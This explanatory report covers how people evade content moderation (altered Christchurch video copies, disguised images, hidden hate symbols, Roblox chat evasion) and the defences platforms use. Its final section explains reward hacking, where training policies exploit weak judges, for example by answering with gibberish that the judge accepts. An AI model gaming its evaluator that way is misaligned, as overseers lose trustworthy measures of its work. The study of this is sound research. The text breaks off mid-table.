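The averages include the CertPHash version that matched every unrelated pair, but leaving it out raises the 11.8% only to about 13.5%. With both protections, the better-informed attacker succeeded in 0.09% of cases when limited to the smallest changes tested, and in 30.8% with the largest, which visibly degraded the pictures.

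Smoothing also provides a mathematical guarantee. If the software is confident that at least a share p of the noisy comparisons will give a match, no change smaller than R can reverse the verdict:

R = σ × Φ⁻¹(p)

Here σ is the strength of the noise, and Φ⁻¹ is the inverse of the normal distribution's cumulative curve. If p is one half, R is zero and there is no guarantee. If p is 0.84, R is about equal to σ. In tests, the protected hashes often withstood changes much larger than the guaranteed range.

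Hardening works only if the platform can alter an image before anyone else gets a copy. That may suit a photographer who wants to detect unauthorised copies, or a company that generates images. It can't help with abuse imagery that is already circulating, so a platform would have to rely on smoothing, which barely reduced the success of black-box attacks. Smoothing also takes more computation, because it requires many comparisons instead of one.

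The protection can also make a hash worse at recognising ordinary copies. With NeuralHash, DualShield cut the better-informed attacker's success rate from 100% to 20.6%, but it raised the share of ordinary edited copies that the software missed from zero to 7.7%. Suppose people upload 10,000 copies of listed images and 100 of them are attacks of this kind. At these rates, the original hash would miss all 100 attacks but no ordinary copies, while the protected hash would miss about 21 attacks and 762 ordinary copies. The protected hash would miss fewer images overall only if attacks made up more than about 9% of the copies.

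## Re-edited video and disguised images in circulation

On 15 March 2019, a gunman killed 51 people at two mosques in Christchurch, New Zealand, and broadcast the attack live on Facebook. Over the next 24 hours, Facebook removed about 1.5 million copies of the video. The company had a fingerprint of the original, but many of the copies no longer looked much like it. Some people had altered the video to evade detection, while others had filmed it off a screen.

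### The Christchurch video

Facebook's classifiers didn't detect the broadcast. In *A Further Update on New Zealand Terrorist Attack*, Guy Rosen, the company's vice president of product management, explained that the company had too few examples of such footage to train them on. Live streams of violent video games look similar, and if the software flagged thousands of those, reviewers could miss the real attacks.

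The live broadcast drew fewer than 200 views, and nobody reported it until 12 minutes after it ended. The video had about 4,000 views in total before Facebook removed it. By then, a user of 8chan, an anonymous message board, had posted a link to a copy on a file-sharing site. Many later copies showed the same browser toolbar as that one, so Facebook believes the video spread more widely from there.

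Facebook blocked more than 1.2 million copies at upload in the first 24 hours and removed about 300,000 others after people had posted them. Its software stopped roughly four in five of the copies that Facebook knew about. The true share was lower, because this estimate leaves out copies that Facebook hadn't yet found.

Facebook identified more than 800 visually distinct variants. Each had nearly 1,900 copies on average, so most people were probably uploading a version that somebody else had made. Once Facebook had fingerprinted a popular variant, it could block many uploads.

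Rosen attributes the variants to two groups. A "core community of bad actors" kept uploading versions edited to defeat Facebook's detection. A much broader group accidentally made matching harder when they filmed a television or computer with a phone, recorded their own screen, or passed on a clip someone else had recorded. Websites that wanted traffic also re-cut the video into new formats. Some people who shared it supported the killer, but others were curious or wanted to condemn the violence.

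Facebook published no figures for the two groups, so we can't work out how much deliberate evasion took place from either the 800 variants or the 300,000 late removals. Rosen's comparison with official Islamic State propaganda suggests that accidental changes mattered a lot. Facebook's matching software had worked well against that propaganda, which goes to a committed following and is not shared by mainstream news organisations or large numbers of ordinary users.

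Facebook banned every copy of the video, including excerpts in news reports, regardless of the uploader's motive. Motive probably did affect whether people tried again after Facebook blocked a clip, since someone determined to spread the video will make another version, but someone who has filmed the evening news has little reason to.

### Matching the soundtrack

Filming a screen can change the picture a great deal, because the phone may capture it at an angle, with reflections and part of the room around it. The sound usually changes less. Audio matching makes use of this. It computes a fingerprint from the soundtrack, typically from how the strength of different pitches varies over time, and compares it with the fingerprints of known recordings.

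Facebook was still developing its audio matching when the attack happened. Sonderby, one of the company's lawyers, writes in *Update on New Zealand* that Facebook started using it because screen recordings were harder to detect. Rosen reports that audio matching found videos whose images had changed too much for the other software to recognise, but neither Rosen nor Sonderby says how many.

Audio matching can't find a copy that has lost its original soundtrack. It can also flag news reports that play the sound over different pictures. Facebook wanted to remove those reports too in this case, but with most other material, flagging them could be a mistake.

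Some copies escaped all of these checks. NBC News found more than a dozen on Facebook six months after the attack, according to the Tech Transparency Project's *A Year Later, Christchurch Attack Videos Still on Facebook* (2020). A year after the attack, the project, a watchdog group, found eight copies, all of which appeared to have been online since shortly after the shooting. Some looked like recordings of another screen, others had added music, and at least one was in black and white.

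Eight is very few compared with the 4.5 million pieces of content related to the attack that Facebook had removed by then, but it includes only what one group found. Two of the eight carried a warning about graphic content, which suggests that Facebook had noticed the violence without recognising the video.

### How companies share each new variant

People also uploaded the video to other sites. At the peak, YouTube received one attempted upload per second, according to a summary of The Atlantic's *Why The New Zealand Shooting Video Keeps Circulating* (2019). If each company had to find every variant itself, a version that Facebook had already blocked could still spread elsewhere.

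Technology companies share digital fingerprints, called hashes, of terrorist material through the Global Internet Forum to Counter Terrorism (GIFCT), a non-profit that began in 2017 with four member companies. Facebook added hashes of more than 800 versions of the Christchurch video to GIFCT's database. GIFCT's *2025 Annual and Transparency Report* (2026) describes the process. A company that finds terrorist material adds its hash to the database if the material meets GIFCT's criteria, without including any information about the user. Other members can then check new uploads against the database. If an upload matches, the member that received it can have a person review it, and then decides what to do under its own rules.

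According to GIFCT's website, the database contains both perceptual and cryptographic hashes, so a single video can have several hashes. At the end of 2025, it held about 2.4 million hashes for about 408,000 distinct items, mostly images, along with some 79,000 videos. The Christchurch attack accounted for 90,772 hashes, but the number of variants was probably much smaller.

A new variant can still spread on platforms that don't use the database. X, one of the founding members, left the forum in 2025. TikTok joined that year but isn't among the companies that GIFCT lists as using the database or preparing to. Members also sometimes delete hashes, for example because they no longer have the original file to check.

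Sharing can also spread mistakes, since a hash that one company adds in error may flag permitted content on many other sites. Members can say whether they agree with an entry, but by the end of 2025 only about 2% of hashes had any such feedback, nearly all of it favourable. That feedback is hard to generalise to the other 98%, so the human check after a match remains important.

### Attacks since 2024

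GIFCT also coordinates its members' responses to particular attacks. By its own count, it activated this process 14 times in 2025, up from seven in 2024. Some of the increase may be because the forum revised the process in September 2025 to cover a broader range of harms. Eight of the activations concerned events in the United States, and the others concerned events in Finland, Britain, Indonesia, India, Australia and Russia.

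Only two of the 14 let members add footage the attacker had produced to the database. Both concerned stabbings that the attacker had livestreamed, one in Pirkkala, Finland, in May and the other in Odintsovo, near Moscow, in December. Such cases have become more common, with seven more between January and early October 2026, according to GIFCT's *Incident Response Activity*.

GIFCT members added about 6,681 "visually distinct items" in less than 32 hours after the Odintsovo attack (GIFCT, *Incident Response*, 2025). They added far fewer after later attacks. There were about 45 items after an attack in Trescore Balneario, Italy, in March 2026 (GIFCT, 2026), about 110 after one in San Diego in May (GIFCT, 2026), and about 6 after one in Montreal in June (GIFCT, *Incident Response*, 2026).

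These counts include still images as well as video. They also depend on how widely the footage spread and how many companies submitted what they found. In its report on 2024, the forum attributed the steady arrival of new hashes to people trying to evade detection, but as with Christchurch, people may have made some of the new versions by accident.

The figure of 6,681 supposedly distinct items for Odintsovo may be a count of hashes rather than variants. GIFCT's annual report lists 6,652 hashes for the attack, slightly fewer than the number of items, although the database as a whole has about six hashes per item. If GIFCT did count hashes, there were probably fewer than 6,681 different versions. The figures therefore don't establish that people altered this video eight times as much as the one from Christchurch.

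### Disguised advertisements on Chinese platforms

People also disguise new pictures, which aren't on any shared list, to get them past classifiers.

In *Stealthy Porn*, Yuan, Tang and colleagues (2019) looked for such disguises on two Chinese platforms, Weibo and the forum Baidu Tieba. Both prohibited pornography, but spammers posted it there to advertise sex apps, gambling sites and other businesses. The researchers collected about 4.04 million images in 2018.

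The researchers found the disguised images by considering what an advertiser had to leave visible. The picture needed a web address, account name or scannable code so that people could contact the seller, and some of the sexual content had to remain clear enough to attract attention. Their software therefore kept only pictures with text or a code, located any people in them, and checked each person separately, so that disguises elsewhere in the picture interfered less.

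They then ran the suspicious pictures through four widely available pornography detectors and kept those that at least one had missed. This left 4,353, or about one in every 930 images collected. The detectors caught these shares of them:

| Detector | Disguised images caught |
|---|---|
| Yahoo | 39.7% |
| Baidu | 35.5% |
| Google | About 30% |
| Clarifai | 28.5% |

All four detectors missed 35.6% of the images. These rates overstate how often the detectors failed, because the researchers had excluded every disguised picture that all four caught. Some of the 4,353 images may also have been innocent pictures that the researchers' software flagged by mistake, and these would count as misses for any detector that correctly let them through. In a test on 500 images, half of them disguised advertisements, about 9% of the pictures the software flagged were innocent.

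The disguises were easy to see. Nearly half of the pictures had added visual noise, about a third had something covering part of the image, and others were rotated, blurred or recoloured. Researchers who study attacks on image classifiers usually look for changes too small for a person to notice. Yuan and colleagues searched for high-quality pictures that had such changes and had evaded all four detectors, but found none.

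Their software could probably have found such pictures, since it caught 196 of 200 that the researchers had made. More likely, spammers didn't need them. An invisible change takes technical skill, and customers evidently tolerated obviously altered pictures.

Spammers also reused their material. In the largest campaign, 1,238 of the 1,325 pictures were variants of a single image. Across the collection, more than 90% of pictures shared sexual content with at least one other. On Baidu Tieba, 251 accounts posted one advertisement a total of 4,171 times. A platform that had identified a few of the pictures could therefore have found many of the rest by matching, whereas a classifier had to judge each one as new.

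The findings come from Chinese platforms in 2018, where strict censorship gave advertisers a strong reason to disguise pornography. A small check of Twitter found only 6 such images among 80,000. Companies have replaced or updated their detectors since then, so the detection rates are mainly of historical interest.

### Hateful messages hidden in ordinary scenes

Image generators can disguise a word or symbol in a different way, by forming it from the light and dark areas of an ordinary-looking scene, such as a forest or a busy street. The word or symbol becomes clearer when the viewer steps back. Artists have made popular optical illusions with this technique, and people have also used it to circulate antisemitic and neo-Nazi images. Because a generator can put the same symbol into any number of new scenes, a list of known images would miss most of them.

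Qu, Yang and colleagues (2025), in *Hate in Plain Sight*, tested whether moderation software could detect these illusions. They generated 1,860 pictures by combining 62 slurs and hate symbols with 30 ordinary scenes. Three team members judged the message recognisable in 1,571 of them. They noticed it immediately in 1,031, but only after blurring or shrinking the picture in the other 540.

The researchers tested six moderation classifiers and nine vision-language models, which can answer questions about a picture. The table shows how often some of them flagged the hateful messages when shown plainly and when hidden in a scene:

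| Software | Slurs, plain | Slurs, hidden | Symbols, plain | Symbols, hidden |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Q16, an open-source classifier | 69.6% | 20.9% | 84.6% | 24.5% |
| Microsoft's newer moderation service | 21.7% | 0.2% | 43.6% | 0.2% |
| GPT-4o | 100% | 2.3% | 100% | 3.2% |
| Gemini 2 | 87.0% | 3.0% | 89.7% | 4.3% |

Q16 was the best classifier. Among the vision-language models, LLaVA-Next, an open model, scored highest, with 10.2% for slurs and 9.0% for symbols when instructed to look for the overall pattern step by step.

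GPT-4o recognised every message when it was shown plainly, so its problem was detecting the hidden messages rather than judging them. The researchers confirmed this with harmless illusions that each hid a single digit, which every model identified less than 10% of the time.

Qu and colleagues trace the failure to the part of the software that turns a picture into numbers. They examined CLIP, which several of the open models use for this. CLIP learned from photographs paired with captions, which usually describe the most obvious subject, so it gave similar numbers to pictures of the same scene even when their messages differed.

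Some viewers will also miss a message hidden this way. The annotators initially overlooked 59% of the hidden slurs, even though they knew which messages to look for, so people scrolling through a feed would presumably miss more. But a message didn't have to be well hidden to get past GPT-4o, which flagged only about 5% of the slurs and 4% of the symbols that the annotators had spotted at once.

All of these models are now old, and newer ones may do much better. Even the old ones improved greatly when the researchers removed distracting detail by blurring each picture and increasing its contrast before testing it. GPT-4o's detection rate rose from about 3% to 70%, and Q16's from 21% to 82%. Those figures cover only hateful pictures, so they don't show how many harmless ones the models would flag after the same treatment.

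The researchers did include harmless illusions when they trained a classifier for this task. It caught 94.7% of the hateful ones, and 93.1% of its flags were correct. Half of the test pictures were hateful, so it wrongly flagged about 7% of the harmless illusions. The hateful pictures used for training and testing came from the same 62 messages and 30 scenes, so the classifier may do worse on a symbol it has never seen.

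## How platforms respond and what each response costs

Qu and colleagues could train a classifier to find messages hidden in pictures because they had generated more than a thousand examples. A company can likewise train a classifier to detect most kinds of evasion once it has examples of them. It can also ban more words, examine whole conversations or ask people who know a community what a post means. Each response has drawbacks, and users who have broken no rule often bear some of them.

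### Longer word lists and restored characters

The easiest response is to add each new spelling to a word list, which blocks it at once. Roblox (2025) says it built its first text filter from rules more than a decade ago and introduced a machine-learning filter about five years ago. Because retraining a model takes time, the company is now looking at rules again and may have AI write them from users' reports. Kaushik and colleagues also recommend simple matching for altered spellings. It needs little computing power, so language models can be reserved for harder problems such as grooming, in which an adult gradually gains a child's trust in order to exploit them.

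Users get around a blocklist by respelling the word again, as they did about 40 times for each banned tag on Instagram. A company can try to list the variants in advance, but if they are ordinary words, the list will also block innocent posts. On Weibo, by the 2015 estimate, this would have blocked nearly 20 million such posts a day.

Changing swapped symbols and look-alike letters back to the original letters handles many spellings at once, also at little cost, but it can get gamers who write that way for fun wrongly flagged. The detector that Huertas-García and colleagues built only marks respelled words, so another tool or a person can still decide whether the post breaks a rule. Restoring the original letters doesn't help when users split a message over several lines, as they often did on Roblox.

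### Retraining on recent evasions

Roblox blocks most users from sharing or asking for personal information, such as phone numbers and account names on other apps. An adult who wants to exploit a child may try to move the conversation to an app with less supervision. Many players have innocent reasons for asking, such as arranging a game, but the company says it is difficult to tell their requests from harmful ones. It relaxes the restrictions only for adults and for users aged 13 to 17 who have verified each other.

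Standard detection tools look for names, numbers and addresses, so they miss people who hint at an app without naming it. Roblox (2025) describes a classifier, in use since late 2024, that also looks for these hints. To keep it up to date, the company had to find new disguises among 6.1 billion chat messages a day. It selected messages that the classifier had labeled with low confidence, and messages from users whom the classifier had flagged in some conversations but not in later ones, since some of these users had probably found a way past it.

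After people labelled these messages, Roblox added artificial chats about rarer kinds of information, such as email addresses. It also had moderators and language models try to beat the classifier, and trained it on the attempts it missed.

In the company's own test, the classifier caught 98% of attempts in English and wrongly flagged 1% of other chats. Suppose one in 1,000 of Roblox's daily messages were such an attempt, and the same rates applied to single messages. The classifier would catch about 6 million attempts a day and miss 122,000, but it would wrongly flag about 61 million innocent messages. Roblox could reduce the wrong flags by raising the threshold for flagging a message, but it would then miss more attempts.

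Outsiders have seen some attempts get through. Kaushik and colleagues found requests for contact details and invitations to other apps in the chats they recorded in 2024 and 2025. In November 2025, the month Roblox published the 98% figure, a reporter for the Irish broadcaster RTÉ used test accounts posing as children and saw older players trying to move younger ones to private messaging apps (*Serious child protection concerns emerge over online gaming platform Roblox*, 2025). Both observations are compatible with the company's figure, since 2% of attempts could still be many. But neither gives an independent miss rate, and some of Kaushik and colleagues' recordings may be older than the classifier.

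The classifier may also have become less effective as users changed their language. In the 2025 test, it scored 94% on F1, which combines precision and recall. On a newer collection of chats, this first version scored 63% and the second version scored 91%, according to Roblox's notes on the second version. New disguises may not explain the whole drop. In the newer test, the first version saw only one person's messages, while the second also saw the replies. The newer chats may also have included more languages that the first version didn't cover, since the second covers 189 languages instead of 17.

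Running such a classifier on every message takes a lot of computing power. Roblox's filter for personal information handles up to 370,000 requests a second, and the company had to move it to graphics processors and use smaller models that imitate larger ones. The improved filter produced 30% fewer wrongful flags and detected 25% more personal information.

Roblox trains its filters to remove anything that might break a rule, even if that may mean more wrongful flags. It is hard to tell how often the filters flag content wrongly. The company reports that as little as 0.01% of the content users uploaded between February and December 2024 violated its rules. But in the games that Kaushik and colleagues recorded, the filter masked all or part of 4.3% of messages. The two figures are unlikely to both be typical unless Roblox leaves most masked messages out of its count of violations.

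### Judging conversations and accounts

The second version of the classifier reads a message together with the surrounding chat. This makes it harder for users to evade the classifier by splitting a request over several lines or having two people each supply part of the information. Grooming can take much longer, and it can happen without any single message breaking a rule. To detect it, Roblox (2025) built Sentinel, a system that looks for patterns in a user's messages over time.

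Sentinel has two collections of example messages. One comes from users with a long record of good behaviour, and the other contains about 13,000 examples from conversations that moderators removed for endangering children. The software turns each new message into an embedding, a list of numbers that represents its meaning, and compares it with the examples using cosine similarity:

similarity = (a · b) / (|a| × |b|)

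Here a and b are two embeddings. The similarity is 1 if they point in the same direction and 0 if they are at right angles. "Hey, how are you?" is closer to the harmless examples, while "Where are you from?" is closer to the harmful ones. The software ignores messages that aren't close to either set.

One question about where somebody lives isn't enough for a flag, so Sentinel also examines how a user's scores are distributed. Roblox found that an average could hide the problem, because people with bad intentions mix a few risky messages into a lot of harmless chat. Sentinel therefore measures skewness, which is high when a few scores are far above the rest. The usual formula is:

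skewness = average of ((score − mean) / standard deviation)³

Suppose one user sends 97 messages that score 0 and three that score 1. The mean is 0.03 and the skewness is about 5.5. Another user's messages all score close to 0.03, spread evenly above and below it, so the mean is the same but the skewness is zero. Skewness can't be the only test, because it is also zero for a user who sends equal numbers of risky and harmless messages. Sentinel can also flag a user whose messages closely match the harmful examples overall.

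Trained analysts, many of them former CIA or FBI agents, then review the flagged cases. In the first half of 2025, Sentinel helped Roblox send about 1,200 reports of possible child exploitation to the National Center for Missing and Exploited Children. Sentinel accounted for 35% of the cases the company detected. That share rose to nearly 70% for the year to 7 August 2026, according to PocketGamer.biz's *Roblox open-sources three safety models through ROOST*.

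Those percentages cover only the cases that Roblox found, so they don't show how many Sentinel missed. Roblox also hasn't published a rate of wrongful flags or said how many innocent people its analysts investigated. An independent test suggests that wrongful flags can be common. Kaushik and colleagues had an open language model, gpt-oss-120b, check 2,000 stretches of chat, each 50 messages long, for unsafe material. It caught 71% of the unsafe stretches, but only 31% of its flags were correct. Sentinel works differently and uses far more history, so it may do better.

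Judging accounts also reduces users' privacy. Sentinel captures chat in one-minute snapshots and uses them to build risk profiles of users, including those who have done nothing wrong. Kaushik and colleagues suggest reserving slower, more careful checks for users whom the filter has often blocked, partly because monitoring every conversation would take too much computing power. They also suggest sharing those users' records between games. That would make it harder for them to start again in another game, but users who had often been wrongly flagged would face stricter moderation in every game that shared the records.

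### Large language models

A large language model can recognise many disguised words that a classifier has never seen. It costs more to run than a small classifier but less than a human moderator. Meta has already replaced about half of its requests for human review with language models and plans to exceed 90% for some kinds of content, according to The Decoder's *Meta employees warn AI moderation rollout is too fast*. The change could save billions of dollars a year, though Meta says its reason is quality.

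Meta reports that its language models make 13% fewer errors than people and catch 10% more violations. In early tests on adult sexual solicitation, it reported a much larger improvement, with "over 60%" fewer mistakes, so results from one kind of violation may be a poor guide to the rest. Meta also says its newer systems find 5,000 scam attempts a day that no review team had caught (MediaPost, *Meta To Rely More Heavily On AI For Content Moderation*). None of these figures is specific to altered text. The Oversight Board, which Meta set up to review its moderation decisions, considers the new approach promising but warns in *Meta’s Latest Approach Helps Deliver Content Moderation At Scale* that AI systems still struggle with sarcasm, humour and coded language.

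Roblox has published figures that bear more directly on evasion. It tested several safety models on real chats and on artificial ones that it had built around evasion techniques. These are some of their F1 scores:

| Model | Real Roblox chats | Artificial chats with evasion |
|---|---|---|
| Roblox's classifier, version 2 | 90.5% | 88.8% |
| Roblox's classifier, version 1 | 63.4% | 64.7% |
| Qwen3Guard, a language model for safety checks | 15.6% | 66.2% |
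| Llama Guard 4, Meta's equivalent | 21.9% | 54.6% |
| OpenAI's privacy filter | 21.0% | 58.2% |

On real chats, OpenAI's filter and an unrelated one called Piiranha got the same low score, 20.98%. A filter that flagged every chat would get the same score if about 12% of them were violations, so both filters may have done no better than flagging everything.

Roblox chose the tests and trained its own model for this task, which gave that model an advantage. The other models were built to find explicit personal information or other kinds of harm, and may never have been trained on Roblox's rule against hinting at another app. Still, a company that replaced a specialised classifier with a general safety model could miss many more violations of its own rules.

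ROOST, a non-profit that distributes free safety tools, describes how companies can pair fast, cheap models with slower ones that reason about a post. This saves money, but if the slower model checks only the posts that the cheap one flags, a disguised post that gets past the cheap model never reaches the slower one. Language models also miss some disguises, including many of the code words in the COVID-19 experiment by Fillies and colleagues.

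### Telling users less

A chat filter could make testing harder by rejecting a whole message instead of masking the words that triggered it. Users would then learn as little from each attempt as Lowd and Meek's spammers did.

In recent experiments, Roblox told users when their messages broke a rule and gave some of them time-outs. The filter then blocked 5% fewer messages, and moderators imposed 6% fewer penalties following abuse reports. The fall in penalties makes it more likely that some users behaved better, since the fall in blocked messages alone could also mean that users had become better at evading the filter. Both effects are small, and Roblox didn't report the effects of notifications and time-outs separately.

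People who aren't told why a post disappeared also can't easily correct an honest mistake or appeal. The platform then loses information it could get from appeals. Roblox, for example, adds the decisions it overturns on appeal to its training data. Some users guess at the reason, as the makers of Chinese film videos did when they disguised words that platforms may never have blocked.

### Asking people who know the community

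People who know a community can recognise references that neither software nor an ordinary moderator understands. The best reviewer depends on the kind of disguise, according to *Beyond Algorithmic Detection* (Agarwal and Falade, 2026). Agarwal and Falade examined 721,236 climate discussions on Reddit and selected 13,780 posts that scored highly on a measure of evasion.

Agarwal and Falade distinguish two kinds of knowledge. The first is an awareness of how language works, which lets readers notice euphemisms. It worked in both expert and non-expert communities. The second is enough scientific knowledge to tell when a writer is misusing technical terms. Only expert communities recognised this disguise, and the harm attributed to such posts was 16.5% lower there. Recognising euphemisms brought no such reduction. Agarwal and Falade therefore recommend teaching ordinary users to recognise euphemisms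 and sending posts that misuse technical language to specialists.

The 16.5% is based on harm ratings that Agarwal and Falade obtained from a language model, not on observed harm to people. The model's agreement with a consensus of experts was 0.73 on Cohen's kappa, where 0 is the agreement expected by chance and 1 is perfect. That is good enough for studying a large collection of posts, but the model can still misjudge individual ones. Agarwal and Falade believe the approach would also work for health and politics, where experts may disagree more.

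Expert review is slow, so a company can use it only for a small sample. Even trained reviewers may disagree. Roblox gives the same examples to several people and aims for at least 80% agreement. It treats lower agreement as a sign that its rule or training may be unclear. Codes also change, so a platform has to keep consulting people who follow the community.

### Ofcom's measure on intimate images

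Recognizing a known image doesn't require interpreting a code. On 18 May 2026, Ofcom, the UK's communications regulator, decided to recommend that certain online services use hash matching to find intimate images shared without consent. Ofcom's *Detecting intimate image abuse* (2026) explains that victims struggle to get such images removed and fear that they will reappear. Generative AI is adding to the problem.

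Ofcom's *Draft amendments to Illegal content Codes of Practice for user-to-user services* (2026) sets out which services the measure covers. They must let users share images or videos, and belong to one of these groups:

- services at high risk of intimate image abuse that mainly host pornography, have more than 700,000 monthly users in the UK, or store and share files
- large services at medium or high risk

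The measure applies to images and videos that users share publicly. Companies should check material already on the service within a reasonable time, and new uploads before people can see them or as soon as practical afterwards. A separate measure covers search engines.

Ofcom recommends perceptual hashes, so that software can also find altered copies. A company may use cryptographic hashes for video if its database doesn't support perceptual ones, but these match only exact copies, which leaves a large gap. When a company learns of an abusive image that isn't in its database, it should take reasonable steps to add it. This would also help with altered copies that the software had missed, but only after somebody had found them.

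Ofcom doesn't set a maximum error rate. Companies have to balance precision and recall, taking account of how common the abuse is on their service, how many matches are wrong and how well they can identify the mistakes. They must keep a written record of their reasoning and review the balance at least every six months.

The need for human review depends partly on whether anyone has confirmed what a hash represents. Ofcom recommends the database StopNCII.org, which lets people create a hash on their own device without sending the image to anyone. This protects their privacy but prevents the database's staff from checking the image. A company must therefore review the first upload that matches an unverified hash. If it uses perceptual hashes, it must also review the first match after changing the software's settings.

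The company may remove later matches automatically if it is confident enough in the system. This saves time, but a later match can be wrong even if the first was correct.

Companies also have to review an "appropriate proportion" of matches, but Ofcom doesn't set a percentage. Under Ofcom's *Draft Guidance on appropriate proportion of human review* (2026), companies will probably need more review if they set the software to catch as many images as possible or use unverified hashes. They may need less if the software is reliable and review would delay removing a harmful image. They should also check content the software missed, for example by following up users' complaints. Ofcom adopted the final guidance on 9 September, according to Digital Policy Alert's *Office of Communications released draft guidance on human review*.

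The measure came into force on 30 September 2026. According to Ofcom (2026), companies can use another method if they show it is equally effective, but those that fail in their legal duties risk fines of up to 10% of their worldwide revenue. Ofcom's *Enforcement programme into measures being taken by services* (2026) reports that, by 26 October, the regulator had contacted 25 high-risk services and opened investigations into the providers of two unnamed pornography sites. Several services were adopting StopNCII's system, and several others had blocked UK visitors. Blocking hides the images on those sites from UK users, but the images stay online for everyone else.

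It is too early to say how many of these images the measure has stopped, or whether the people who share them have changed their methods in response. In November, Ofcom went further on child abuse imagery by announcing rules that extend hash matching to more sites, including pornography services, according to the Internet Watch Foundation notice *Ofcom tightens rules on child sexual abuse imagery*.

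### Wrongly flagged speakers and victims of abuse

Victims may still have work to do after a platform correctly removes one copy of an image. Survivors still have to search for images of themselves, and each one they find can start another long process of removal and investigation, according to STV News' *Ofcom's push to tackle intimate image abuse falls short, survivors say*. A match threshold that misses edited copies leaves more of that work to survivors.

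Wrongful flags also do harm. A performer on a pornography site may lose income because the software mistakes a consensual picture for somebody else's. Ofcom's guidance requires companies to consider lost earnings and access. Roblox's classifier may flag a child for asking a new friend which school they go to. Sex educators and people who use reclaimed slurs can have posts about their own lives removed.

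When a post closely matches a known intimate image, a company has a strong case for removing it first and reviewing it soon afterwards. The company can restore a wrongly removed picture, but a victim can't get back every copy that people have downloaded. The case is much weaker for coded words, because the software has no known violation to compare them with and most people who use them may be innocent. For those posts, it makes more sense to check the context, or have a person review the post, before removing anything.

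| Response | What it helps to stop | Main costs |
|---|---|---|
| Add variants to a word list | Known spellings | Blocks ordinary words; needs constant updates |
| Undo character swaps | Symbols and look-alike letters | Flags harmless styles of writing |
| Retrain on recent evasions | New disguises that already appear in posts | Labelling, computing and delay |
| Judge conversations or accounts | Split messages and gradual grooming | Privacy, computing and analysts' time |
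| Use large language models | Many unfamiliar disguises | Slower and dearer than small classifiers; weak on some codes |
| Give less feedback | Repeated testing of a filter | Confusion, fewer appeals and more guesswork |
| Consult people who know the community | Insider references and misused jargon | Slow and practical only for samples |
| Match hashes of intimate images | Known images and many altered copies | Wrongful matches and human review; edited video may escape |

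## How training finds the errors of a cheap judge

To keep its chat classifier up to date, Roblox had moderators and language models try to fool it. When a company trains one AI model on another's verdicts, the training similarly searches for mistakes in those verdicts, even if the company didn't intend it to. Researchers call the model that gives the verdicts the judge and the model being trained the policy. If the judge sometimes accepts a wrong answer, training can make the policy give that answer more and more often.

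Companies use judges because people can't check millions of answers, which is much the same reason that platforms use classifiers. A simple program can mark a maths problem by comparing the policy's answer with the correct one, but it may not recognise that "180 minutes" and "3 hours" are the same. Huang, Zeng and colleagues found in *From Accuracy to Robustness* (2025) that popular programs of this kind rejected 14% of correct answers on average. A medical question may have no single correct answer to compare with. Language models handle both problems better, and companies often choose weak ones partly because strong ones cost much more to run, according to Mahmoud, Rezaei and colleagues in *Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning* (2026).

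### How wrong answers earn rewards

In reinforcement learning, the policy writes several answers to each problem and the judge scores them. The training software then adjusts the policy so that high-scoring answers become more likely and low-scoring ones less likely. A widely used method called GRPO compares each answer with the others in its group:

advantage = (score − average score of the group) / standard deviation of the group's scores

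Suppose the policy writes eight answers, and the judge gives a score of 1 to two of them and 0 to the rest, but only one of those two is right. Both have an advantage of about 1.6, while the six rejected answers have about −0.5. The advantage is calculated only from the judge's scores, so training reinforces the right and wrong answers equally.

This requires no intention to deceive, only that the policy occasionally write a wrong answer that the judge accepts more often than the policy's other answers. Researchers call the result reward hacking. *Reward Hacking in the Era of Large Models*, a survey by Wang, Tian and colleagues (2026), traces it to the information lost when developers reduce everything they want from a model to one score.

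Training can search for a judge's errors far more thoroughly than most people can probe a filter. TikTok creators have to guess the rules from removals and low views, whereas the training software receives a score for every answer. A single run in one of the experiments below produced 76,800 scored answers, more than the number of test messages sent by Lowd and Meek's most persistent spammer. The policy also doesn't have to keep its output readable, as a spammer does, because its only audience is the judge. In one of Huang and colleagues' runs, the policy ended up answering maths problems with a single "{" or a long string of gibberish, and the judge marked these answers as correct.

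### When the score rises and quality falls

Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022), in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*, measured what happens as training optimizes a policy more and more for a flawed score. Human ratings would have cost too much, so they replaced the human raters with a large reward model, the "gold model", which predicts how much people would like an answer. They trained smaller reward models, called proxies, to imitate the gold model's preferences, and then trained policies on the proxies' scores.

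As training went on, the proxy's score kept rising, but the gold model's score rose at first and then fell. This formula fitted the gold scores well:

R(d) = d × (α − β × log d)

R is the improvement in the gold score, and d measures how far training has moved the policy from its starting point. (It is the square root of the Kullback–Leibler divergence, a standard measure of the difference between two probability distributions.) α reflects how much the policy gains early on, and β how quickly the proxy's errors cancel the gain. Setting the slope of the curve to zero gives the peak:

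d = e^(α/β − 1)

For example, if the invented values are α = 1 and β = 0.5, quality peaks at a distance of about 2.7, where it has improved by 1.36. By a distance of 7.4, the policy is no better than when it started. If β is 0.4 instead, quality peaks later, at a distance of 4.5, and improves more, by 1.79.

In the experiments, larger proxies had a lower β and about the same α, so the policy could train against them for longer and improve more before its quality fell. Proxies trained on more examples were also more robust. The policy's size made surprisingly little difference. A 6-billion-parameter policy gained less from training than a 1.2-billion-parameter one, but its gold score peaked at almost the same distance, and the gap between proxy and gold scores was about the same.

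Gao and colleagues attribute the fall in quality mainly to answers unlike any in the proxy's training data. For instance, if longer answers were usually better in that data, the proxy may keep rewarding length after extra length has stopped helping. The researchers thought their models were too weak to manipulate the proxy deliberately, so the fall didn't depend on such manipulation.

To stop training at the peak, a developer needs a trustworthy measure of quality, and developers use a proxy because such a measure is missing or too expensive. Many developers instead penalise the policy for moving far from its starting point. In these experiments, the penalty had much the same effect as stopping early, though Gao and colleagues warn that this may depend on the settings.

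### Which error takes hold first

The curve describes the overall fall in quality, but it can't predict which of a judge's flaws a policy will exploit, and a judge may have dozens. Testing the judge alone may not reveal this either. Huang and colleagues tried a small general-purpose model as a judge, and also a version they had trained further to check answers. Both accepted meaningless symbols as correct in roughly a quarter of tests, and the specially trained version was better at judging ordinary answers. Yet the policy exploited only that version, after about 450 rounds of training.

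Lyu, Zhao and Qin (2026), in *Which Loopholes Get Found?*, argue that the policy's own habits matter too. Training can't reward a pattern that the policy never produces. They therefore calculate each pattern's exposure, which is how often the policy produces it multiplied by how often the judge accepts it. Multiplying by the number of answers in each training step gives the expected number of rewards per step. With 256 answers per step, two patterns might compare like this:

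| Pattern | Share of the policy's answers | How often the judge accepts it | Expected rewards per step |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 1% | 60% | 256 × 0.01 × 0.6 ≈ 1.5 |
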